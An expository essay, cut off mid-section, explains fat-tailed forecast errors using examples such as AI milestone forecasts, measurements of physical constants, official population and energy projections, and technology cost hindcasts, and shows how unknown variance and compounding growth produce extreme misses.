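# Fat-tailed forecast errors and the probability of surprising AI developments

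## What does it mean for a forecast to miss badly?

Forecast errors are the gaps between what forecasters expected and what happened. Most forecasters attach some uncertainty to their predictions, but in many fields, including technology, the largest errors are far larger than that uncertainty would suggest. Statisticians call such errors fat-tailed. They matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone planning for its future has to decide how much probability to give developments that almost no one expects.

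Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, predict the best score any AI system will reach next year on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions marked out of 100. Both expect 50, and the best score turns out to be 67, so both miss by 17 points. But Ruth had given a score of 67 or more a probability of 20%, while Omar had given it 0.1%. Omar's miss is the bad one because he had considered such a high score very unlikely. A single result does not show that Ruth's 20% was right, since 10% or 40% would fit it about as well, but it is much stronger evidence that something was wrong with Omar's forecast.

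Real forecasts of the same event can differ in this way. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

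### Measuring the miss

A forecast distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible outcomes. Ruth's could be a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred at 50 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from the centre, and in a normal distribution about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. Omar's could be a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. These two curves produce Ruth's 20% and Omar's 0.1%.

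The normalised error is the outcome minus the forecast, divided by the standard deviation that the forecaster stated. Ruth's is 17/20, or 0.85, and Omar's is 17/5.5, or 3.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes errors in different kinds of quantities comparable. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018) applied a similar measure to 41,000 scientific measurements, dividing the difference between two measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, so that results from drug trials could be compared with measurements of particle masses.

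Technology forecasts also need the same treatment because their errors grow with the forecasting horizon. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate because each one affects the cost permanently. Even a forecaster who knows the trend exactly should expect the standard deviation of the error after ten years to be about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it is after one. A ten-year error that looks large beside one-year errors may therefore be ordinary for a ten-year forecast.

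Forecasters often state their uncertainty as an interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a given probability. The usual recipe, as Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, sets it out, is

forecast ± z × standard deviation,

where z comes from the normal distribution and equals 1.28 for an 80% interval. Ruth's 80% interval runs from 24 to 76 and contains the outcome. Omar's runs from 43 to 57 and does not. Chatfield points out that the recipe takes two things for granted: that the forecast has no bias, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. He advises forecasters to check the second assumption, and names lopsided errors and heavy tails as the main ways in which it fails.

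Four more terms describe a series of forecasts or the shape of a single forecast. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 of them happen. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability, so if 30 of 50 outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, the coverage is 60%. Comparing actual coverage with the stated probability is a simple check on calibration, and *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses it for economic forecasts. Bias is a tendency for outcomes to fall on one side of the forecasts, as when 18 of 20 benchmark scores are higher than predicted. Spread is the width of a forecast distribution. For example, Ruth's 80% interval is 51 points wide and Omar's is 14.

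### Wrong centre or too little spread

Omar could have avoided his bad miss by either widening his forecast or moving its centre. If he had kept the centre at 50 but widened the standard deviation to 20, he would have given the outcome the same 20% probability as Ruth did. If he had kept his narrow curve but centred it on 60, he would have given the outcome about 10%. We can't tell from one result which change he needed.

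A run of results can show whether a forecaster's centres or standard deviations are wrong, but coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, is not enough to tell which. Suppose one forecaster's centres are always one standard deviation too low, while another's centres are right but the stated standard deviations are only two-thirds of the correct size. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, about 60% of them will fall inside either forecaster's 80% intervals. In 100 forecasts, the first forecaster will see about 39 outcomes above the interval and 1 below it, while the second will see about 20 on each side. Wider intervals would correct the coverage of both, but the first forecaster's centres would still be too low, and coverage would no longer show that anything was wrong.

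*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a histogram that separates the two cases. It shows how often outcomes land at each percentile of their forecast distributions. Ruth's outcome landed at the 80th percentile of her distribution, and Omar's at the 99.9th of his. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram. Forecasts with too little spread often give a U shape, because too many outcomes land near 0 or 100, and forecasts with too much spread give a hump in the middle. Bias gives a triangle that rises towards one end.

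A flat histogram can hide faulty forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always sets the centre half a standard deviation too high, another sets it half a standard deviation too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the spread too wide. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes and the histogram looked flat, although every forecast had the wrong centre or too much spread. Opposite errors can cancel when forecasts are pooled, so a record that mixes forecasts of very different technologies could look well calibrated even if the individual forecasts are not.

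A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In the same simulation, one forecaster ignored all current information and issued the long-run distribution every time. This forecaster was well calibrated, with 90% intervals that covered 90.7% of outcomes, but the intervals were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who used all the available information. Anyone can avoid bad misses by making every distribution very wide. Statisticians therefore look for the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated, and they have scoring rules that reward both calibration and narrowness.

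### Thin and fat tails

The tails of a distribution are its far ends, which contain the extreme outcomes. Their shape determines how much we can infer from the standard deviation about the chance of an extreme error. With some shapes, an error of five standard deviations is practically impossible, but with others, someone who makes many forecasts should expect one every few months.

For several theoretical distributions, Bailey calculated the chance that an error, in either direction, exceeds various multiples of the stated uncertainty. In the exponential distribution, this chance falls by a constant factor with each further unit of stated uncertainty. The Student-t distributions are a bell-shaped family whose tails get lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, increases. At ν = 1 the distribution is the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and as ν grows it approaches the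 normal distribution.

| Distribution of errors | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 5, as odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.000057% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.054% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Exponential | 14% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 1 in 150 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 18% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 26 |
| Cauchy (Student-t, ν = 1) | 30% | 20% | 13% | 1 in 8 |

An error beyond two standard deviations is about four times as likely under a Student-t distribution with ν = 2 as under a normal distribution, a difference that a forecaster with a short record could easily overlook. An error beyond five standard deviations is more than 60,000 times as likely. Someone who makes 100 forecasts a year would expect an error that large about once every 17,500 years if errors were normal, but nearly four times a year if they followed the Student-t with ν = 2.

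The reason is how fast each tail falls. Between three and five standard deviations, the normal probability drops by a factor of about 4,700, and the drop steepens further out. The exponential probability falls by a constant factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit. The Student-t tail follows a power law: far from the centre, the chance of an error larger than z shrinks roughly as 1/z^ν. With ν = 2, doubling the threshold only cuts the chance to about a quarter. In Bailey's figures, it falls from 3.8% beyond five to 1.0% beyond ten.

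A fat tail is one in which large deviations are much more probable than under a normal distribution with the same core width, meaning the width of the central part of the curve. A thin tail falls off about as fast as the normal one or faster. The definition uses core width because the standard deviation can be a poor guide to a fat-tailed distribution. The Student-t with ν = 2, for example, has an infinite standard deviation, so its errors in the table are multiples of the parameter that sets its core width. The exponential distribution in the table has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so part of its excess over the normal comes from its greater width. Even if it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, an error beyond five standard deviations is about 1,500 times as probable as under the normal.

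*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) gives a stricter test. It takes the average of the outcomes beyond some high threshold K and divides it by K. If this ratio approaches 1 as K rises, the tail is thin; if it settles at a number above 1, the tail is fat. For errors beyond five units, the average is about 5.2 under the normal distribution, 6 under the exponential, and about 10 under the Student-t with ν = 2. Taleb treats the exponential, whose average is always one unit past the threshold, as the borderline. Unlike the table, the test shows how far errors go past a high limit. Thin-tailed errors usually exceed it by a little, but a fat-tailed error may be twice the limit, so preparing for an error at the limit does not prepare a planner for the typical error beyond it.

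In fat-tailed domains, rare events dominate the statistics. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) contrasts these with thin-tailed domains, where no single observation in a large sample can change the overall statistics much. If forecast errors have fat tails, a forecaster's ten-year record of small errors is therefore weak evidence about the eleventh year. Whether real errors have fat or thin tails has to be measured.

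### Why the median is not enough

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often reach the public as a single date, the median, which the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. A reader cannot tell from that date alone whether the forecast failed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In the group from a conference on artificial general intelligence, the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2065.

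Treated as a single forecast, those answers give an 80% interval 43 years wide. An arrival in 2031, nine years before the median, would be well inside that interval, and even an arrival in 2023 would be inside it. A second forecast might have the same median of 2040 but an 80% interval from 2036 to 2045. If the early side of that distribution has a normal shape, the probability of an arrival by 2031 was about 1 in 500. An arrival in 2031 would be nine years earlier than the median of both forecasts, but only the second would have missed badly.

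Even a published distribution sometimes doesn't show whether a forecast missed badly. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, asks when an AI system working independently will settle one of a group of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and have the result appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 forecasters had a joint median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. A qualifying solution in December 2026 would come nine years before the median. But the question's scale starts on 1 January 2030, so the forecasters could not divide their 26.5% among the earlier years. They may have seen a 15% chance of success by the end of 2026 or a 2% chance, so we can't tell whether that date was inside their 80% interval.

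### Leaps and stalls

Progress that is much slower than expected can be as improbable under a forecaster's own distribution as progress that is much faster. The 2022 tournament had misses of this kind too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These are large misses, but we can't tell from the medians alone how improbable the forecasters considered such outcomes.

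Errors in forecasting dates are lopsided, because an event can come no earlier than the present but can come centuries late or never. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". As a result, the mean of the conference group's 50% dates was 2073, 33 years later than the median, and the standard deviation was 144 years. One standard deviation below that mean is 1929, so a normalised error makes little sense here. It is safer to give the percentile at which the event fell. Costs and other quantities that grow or shrink by percentages are easier to handle, because a forecaster can work with their logarithms, as Farmer and Lafond do.

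The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Using the record of many technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of roughly 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. No net fall in price over those 17 years would therefore be about as surprising as a price in the lowest 5% of their forecast distribution.

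## How far do real errors exceed the stated uncertainty?

In most fields where researchers have checked, outcomes fall outside the stated uncertainty too often, and the excess is worst for the largest errors. Errors of two standard deviations happen a few times more often than a normal distribution predicts, while errors of five standard deviations can happen tens of thousands of times more often. The best records come from the natural sciences, because scientists keep measuring the same quantities with better instruments. The record for technology is shorter but more encouraging. When researchers replayed past forecasts of technology costs, basing the uncertainty on how much those costs had fluctuated before, the errors were close to the predicted size.

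### Repeated measurements

An error bar on a measurement works like a forecast of what a better instrument will find. Youden remarked in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff took old values of physical constants, such as the speed of light, and counted how often a newer result differed by more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations. They called the share of such results the surprise index. It should be about 2% if errors are normally distributed. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, lists their study among the first attempts to quantify overconfidence in physics. Bailey later compared 320 measurements of seven physical constants and found that 22% of the differences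 exceeded twice the combined uncertainty and 14% exceeded three times, so the share exceeding 2.3 times must lie between 14% and 22%.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, made a similar comparison for 340 quantities: 79 properties of elementary particles, 185 magnetic moments of atomic nuclei, and 76 neutron scattering lengths. He paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one, and kept only pairs in which the new uncertainty was at most a quarter of the old, so that the new value could stand in for the truth. For example, the recommended value for the mass of the electron was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV in 1961. The 1990 value was 0.510999 MeV, 3.3 of the old standard deviations higher.

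Between 15% and 30% of the errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with the 5% expected under a normal distribution. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times the share expected. Roughly 200 pairs of routine measurements of uranium in the soil around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, showed a similar pattern. Lawyers preparing a court case had asked for the repeat measurements.

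Progress in a field does not necessarily make its stated uncertainties more reliable. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but physicists also shrank their error bars. Shlyakhter shows that the ratio of error to stated uncertainty did not fall over time, and that it exceeded two for many of the measurements.

Bailey's 41,000 measurements cover 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measure the same thing without knowing each other's results. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements, and he compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than various multiples of their combined uncertainty. The last column gives ν for the Student-t distribution that best fits each field, and a lower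 ν means fatter tails.

| Field | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory studies | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.000057% | practically 0 | infinite |

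In some fields, scientists judge their ordinary errors quite well but underestimate how often large ones occur, so checking only the small errors would miss the problem. In nuclear physics, 38% of differences exceed the combined uncertainty, close to the 32% that a normal distribution predicts. But 3.3% exceed five times that uncertainty, which is nearly 60,000 times the share that a normal distribution predicts.

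Skill and care can reduce the share of very large errors, though only for some kinds of measurement. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, the best-fit ν was about 10, so very large errors were much rarer. When laboratories from the same group did chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, ν was about 2.

Shlyakhter's figures probably understate the tails, because he left out every error larger than ten standard deviations to exclude outright mistakes in the old measurements. That makes sense for studying instruments, but mistakes also affect anyone who relies on a published figure. Bailey kept even results that scientists later retracted. He also points out that every earlier study to report exponential tails in nuclear or particle physics had excluded some of the data. The largest had rejected the 20% of measurements that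 disagreed most with the rest. Even with those data excluded, these studies found more errors beyond about five standard deviations than an exponential distribution predicts.

### Ranges that people choose

Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them for ranges around quantities that can be looked up (for example, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, 1982; Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1982). Typically, 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside people's 98% intervals, when only 2% should. Specialists also often give ranges that are too narrow when answering questions about their own subject.

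People are less far off in the middle of the distribution. Between 55% and 75% of true values fall outside their 50% intervals, when half should. If errors were normal, the 50% intervals would imply that the true standard deviation is 1.1 to 2.1 times the stated one, while the 98% intervals would imply 1.8 to 3.1 times. Understating the standard deviation by a constant factor would produce the same factor for both, so people's distributions must be somewhat too narrow in the middle and much too thin in the tails.

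Official projections often have a low, a middle and a high figure, with no probability attached. To compare them with outcomes, Shlyakhter assumed that the range from low to high had a 68% chance of containing the truth, which makes half its width the standard deviation. Suppose a country's population is projected to be 10 million, with a low figure of 9.8 million and a high figure of 10.2 million. If the census count is 11 million, the error is five times the standard deviation, so the normalised error is 5. The 68% assumption is generous to forecasters, because a higher probability would imply a smaller standard deviation and therefore a larger normalised error.

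He applied this method to the United Nations' early-1970s projections of national populations in 1985, and to US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. The curves he fitted to the results imply that about 23% of the population errors and 26% of the energy errors exceeded four standard deviations, compared with about 5% for the physics measurements. Population errors were a little smaller for the 37 industrialised countries, which have better data, but still far larger than expected under a normal distribution.

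Those percentages again leave out the worst misses, and here the omissions matter much more than in physics. For the UN population projections, Shlyakhter excluded countries with errors of ten standard deviations or more. That left 114 of the 164 countries in his article and 133 in his book chapter on the same work, so he removed between 31 and 50. In the chapter, he attributes some of these misses to unexpected migration or to governments that misreported their populations for political reasons. In the energy data, he removed errors of more than 100 standard deviations, about a quarter of the roughly 180 sectors in each set of projections. Counting the excluded cases, around 40% of the population errors and 45% of the energy errors exceeded four standard deviations.

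An error of more than 100 standard deviations probably reflects a very narrow range more than a very bad forecast. If the low and high figures are almost equal, even a modest error is many times the distance between them. Forecasters produced these ranges by running a model with different inputs, such as faster or slower economic growth, so a sector that hardly responded to those inputs would get a very narrow range. The range would not account for the possibility that the model was wrong.

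The problem with the energy projections was mainly that their uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Errors fell about equally on both sides, so there was no large bias. The forecasters' calibration did not improve as 1990 approached. Projections from 1987 had somewhat smaller errors than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the normalised errors were about the same.

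Economists who state full probability distributions do better than this, at least over short periods. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to assign probabilities to ranges of economic growth and inflation. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an article on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a test of the answers from 1982 to 2022. Marco Del Negro and two co-authors divided each squared error by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the forecaster's own distribution. The average of these ratios should be 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly.

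When economists forecast one to two years ahead, their errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as their stated standard deviations. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the errors were smaller than the stated standard deviations, so the economists were slightly too cautious. The evidence of overconfidence is firm only for growth forecasts more than 18 months ahead. For inflation, the errors were statistically consistent with the stated uncertainty at every horizon. Individual economists also differed greatly in how much uncertainty they stated. For most of the period, some gave next year's growth a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, while others often gave it more than two.

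### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their random-walk model of technology costs by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date for years whose outcomes are now known. For each of 53 technologies, they estimated the trend and volatility from six years of costs, not from anyone's sense of their own uncertainty, and then forecast the later years in the record. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 8,212 forecasts, including 6,391 for no more than 20 years ahead.

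In the simplest version of the model, the standard deviation of a forecast τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost, and m is the number of yearly changes that the forecaster has seen, in this case five. The τ represents the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m represents the error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further ahead the forecaster extends it. For a forecast ten years ahead, the two terms are 10 and 20, so the standard deviation is about 5.5 times K, compared with 3.2 times K for a forecaster who knows the trend exactly.

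Six years of data also give a poor estimate of K. If costs happen to be unusually steady over those years, the forecaster states too small a standard deviation. Under the model, normalised errors therefore follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, even if every yearly shock is normal. About 0.7% of errors should exceed five standard deviations, roughly 13,000 times the share under a normal distribution. With 30 years of data, the distribution of errors would be much closer to normal.

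The mean square of the real errors was about twice what this simple version predicted, so the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 1.4. Farmer and Lafond then allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, so that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. With a carry-over of 63%, the errors matched the predicted Student-t distribution at horizons from one to 20 years, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that the yearly shocks themselves had fat tails.

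This is the best evidence that forecast errors can be well behaved, but it has some weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carry-over because it made the model fit the errors. When they instead averaged the carry-overs estimated for individual technologies, they got 25%, and with that figure the predicted distribution failed their statistical tests. A forecaster at the time, who couldn't have seen the later errors, would probably have been mildly overconfident. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily and come from only 53 records, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

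The choice of technologies was also favourable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. The 13 they removed included nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. Nobody forecasting from an early date could have known which technologies to leave out. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals, so the result may apply less to fields that change less regularly.

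Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test on 51 of the same technologies. In an experience curve, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. They again estimated the model from six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This time they set the carry-over to 19%, the average of the estimates for individual technologies, instead of tuning it to the forecast errors. The errors were still compatible with the predicted distribution.

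That makes the second test more convincing in one respect, but Lafond and colleagues gave the model the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. This helped only slightly, because production of most of these goods grew at a steady rate, which made forecasts from production similar to forecasts from time alone. They also warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias, because earlier writers on experience curves had chosen the technologies as examples. And they had to drop DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, because they had no production data for it.

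Even with these reservations, the cost model did much better than the population and energy projections. In its worst version, the standard deviations were too small by a factor of 1.4. In the official projections, more than a fifth of errors exceeded four standard deviations, even after the worst were removed. Past volatility includes the effects of strikes, shortages, inventions and other events that a forecaster might not think of. But it can be measured only for quantities with a record of yearly values, and it is a good guide only if future shocks resemble past ones.

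### Experts compared with models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks both kinds of forecast, starting from various past years, against the costs of six energy technologies observed in 2019. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities of different future costs. The models extrapolated costs from either time or deployment, as in the two hindcasting studies.

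The models' ranges were better than the experts' at capturing the observed costs, and their medians were closer to those costs. Meng and colleagues also found that experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than the models', so the experts' ranges were probably too narrow. But every method, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

Wind power shows how far experts' central estimates can move in five years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell much further between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' forecasts of costs in 2050 were 50% lower than in the first survey.

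Whether technology forecasts are too pessimistic or too optimistic seems to depend on which technologies and forecasting methods we look at. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most models of energy and the economy have overestimated the costs of renewable technologies. But for the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias in either direction, and beyond that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

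Experts may be more useful when asked about features of a technology they can already observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customised for each site. The researchers then used the record of similar technologies to turn those ratings into a range of possible costs. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The test covered only three technologies, and the researchers ran it after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

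## Why do ordinary uncertainties produce extreme errors?

Forecast errors can have fat tails even when every source of uncertainty is ordinary. Forecasters seldom know how large their errors usually are, and this alone turns a normal distribution into a fat-tailed one. Small errors in a growth rate compound over the years. Forecasts also tend to share assumptions, so one mistake can make many of them wrong at once.

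### Not knowing the standard deviation

Suppose that four in five technologies progress steadily, and forecasts of them have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The fifth is erratic, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of technology this is has to average the two distributions. The chance of an error beyond 5, in either direction, is

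0.8 × 0.00006% + 0.2 × 9.6% = 1.9%.

Almost all of the extreme errors come from the erratic technologies. An error of 5 is practically impossible when the standard deviation is 1, but it is only 1.7 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 3.

A single normal curve with the same average variance does not reproduce this result. That variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so the standard deviation is 1.61. A normal curve with that standard deviation puts only 0.19% of errors beyond 5.

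| Size of error | Average of the two distributions | Single normal with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 1 | 40% | 54% |
| Beyond 2 | 14% | 21% |
| Beyond 3 | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Beyond 5 | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| Beyond 10 | 0.017% | 0.00000006% |

The average has fewer moderate errors than the single normal but many more extreme errors. A forecaster who used the single normal would seem too cautious most of the time but would be unprepared for the largest errors.

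Uncertainty about the standard deviation makes extreme errors more likely, even when the estimate is right on average. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) considers a case where the true standard deviation is equally likely to be above or below the stated one by the same proportion. If that proportion is 50%, the true value is either 0.5 or 1.5 times the stated one, and errors beyond five stated standard deviations are about 750 times as likely as under a normal distribution with the stated value. This is because the higher value greatly increases the chance of such errors, while the lower value can only remove a chance that was already tiny.

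The 50% is itself an estimate, and so is any estimate of how wrong it might be. Taleb and Cirillo calculate what happens when a forecaster adds further layers of doubt. With a 10% error at each of five layers, the variance rises by only 5%, but errors beyond five standard deviations become 146 times as likely. (The captions of the paper's two tables swap the error rates, and 146 belongs to the 10% rate.)

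Taleb (2012) argues in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* that even a 0.01% error at every layer, repeated forever, leads to explosive results. This depends on the errors not shrinking from one layer to the next. If the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, Taleb and Cirillo find that the variance rises by at most 23%, however many layers there are, though the tails are still fatter than those of a normal distribution.

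### How the tail gets its shape

Shlyakhter used an unknown standard deviation to explain the roughly exponential tails he had found in physical measurements and official projections. Let x be the normalised error and t the ratio of the true standard deviation to the stated one. For a given t, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation t:

p(x given t) ∝ (1/t) × exp(−x²/2t²).

The forecaster doesn't know t, so the next step is to average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability f(t):

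p(x) ∝ ∫ (1/t) × exp(−x²/2t²) × f(t) dt.

If f(t) has a sharp peak near 1, the result is close to a normal distribution. Shlyakhter supposed instead that f(t) is broad, and that for large t it falls off like a normal curve of width u, as exp(−t²/2u²). Multiplying the two exponentials gives exp(−S), where

S = x²/2t² + t²/2u².

The x²/2t² part of S is large when t is small, because the error would be many true standard deviations, and the t²/2u² part is large when t is large, because such a serious understatement is unlikely. S is smallest at t² = u|x|, where the two parts are equal and add up to |x|/u. For large errors, values of t near that point contribute most of the integral, so the tail is roughly exponential, falling as exp(−|x|/u).

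With u = 1, for example, an error of nine stated standard deviations most probably arises when the true standard deviation is three times the stated one and the outcome lies three true standard deviations from the forecast. S is then 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, and exp(−9) is about 1 in 8,000. If the stated standard deviation were correct, S would be 40.5, and exp(−40.5) is about 1 in 400 million billion. These figures leave out factors that change more slowly, but they show why a combination of two fairly unlikely mistakes is so much more probable than one extraordinary error.

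Shlyakhter calls this a heuristic argument. When he fitted the model to data, he assumed that t was never below 1, because experts are mostly overconfident. He found that u was about 1 for measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections.

The tail is fatter still when a forecaster estimates the standard deviation from a limited record. Statistics textbooks contain the standard result, which Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applies to economics. Suppose a forecaster has made n past errors, with no bias and a mean square of s², and had no idea beforehand of the scale of the errors. The next error, e, then follows a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom:

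p(e) ∝ (1 + e²/ns²)^(−(n+1)/2).

This power law comes from uncertainty about the true standard deviation. If the standard deviation were M times as large as the record suggests, each small past error would have been roughly 1/M as likely, and all n together roughly 1/Mⁿ as likely. The plausibility of a large M therefore falls only as a power of M, and so does the chance of an error M times the usual size.

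Even after 30 past errors, the chance that the next one exceeds five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 43,000, which is 40 times the chance under a normal distribution. Weitzman points out that we learn most about the middle of a distribution from experience, because we observe so few extreme events. A forecaster's estimate of the far tail therefore depends heavily on what they assumed before seeing any data.

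### How growth compounds

Suppose a technology's performance doubles at regular intervals. A 64-fold rise takes six doublings, which is 42 months if each takes seven months and 24 months if each takes four. A forecaster who expects seven-month doublings when the true interval is four months will predict the 64-fold rise 18 months too late. For month 24, when performance has actually risen 64-fold, the forecaster will predict a rise of only about 11-fold, which is too low by a factor of about six.

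The error grows because the forecaster applies the wrong rate in every month. The two paths differ by about 0.11 doublings a month, which comes to 2.6 doublings after 24 months and 4.5 after 42, when the faster path is 23 times as high as the slower one. For the same reason, an error in the estimated trend is so damaging at long horizons in Farmer and Lafond's cost model.

Compounding can cause bad misses when a forecaster treats the measured growth rate as exact. A forecaster who works with logarithms and states a realistic uncertainty about the rate will get a suitably wide range for the level.

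An uncertain rate of progress makes errors about dates more lopsided, because the time needed is the remaining distance divided by the rate. Suppose a forecaster expects 0.2 doublings a month, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Six doublings should then take 30 months. If the rate is two standard deviations higher, they take 20 months, ten fewer than expected, but if it is two standard deviations lower, they take 60 months, 30 more than expected.

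Weitzman describes a similar effect in climate science, citing a 2007 article by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in degrees Celsius, is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures the strength of feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Raising g from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the warming from 3°C to 4°C, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the warming from 6°C to 12°C. Normal uncertainty about g therefore produces a fat upper tail for temperature.

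Uncertainty about a rate mostly fattens the late tail of a date forecast. For an event to come very early, the rate must be much higher than expected or the goal much closer. If the goal in the example needed only an eightfold rise, or three doublings, reaching it would take 15 months at the expected rate. Forecasters often know less about how far away a goal is than about how fast a technology is improving, especially if no one has reached a similar goal.

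Pass/fail milestones make this worse because they don't show progress until the technology reaches them. On the slower path above, the technology has completed more than half of its six doublings after 24 months, but someone who checks only for the 64-fold rise sees no progress.

Progress can be even harder to see on tasks with many steps. Suppose a system must get 100 steps right in a row, and its mistakes are independent. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, 90%. Anyone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost constant failure and then sudden success, although the system had been getting more reliable all along. A forecaster could have anticipated the change by measuring the error rate on single steps.

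### One mistake, many errors

Forecasts often combine several uncertain quantities. Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, describe sea-level rise as roughly the product of five such quantities: population, energy use per person, carbon dioxide per unit of energy, warming per unit of carbon dioxide, and sea-level rise per degree of warming.

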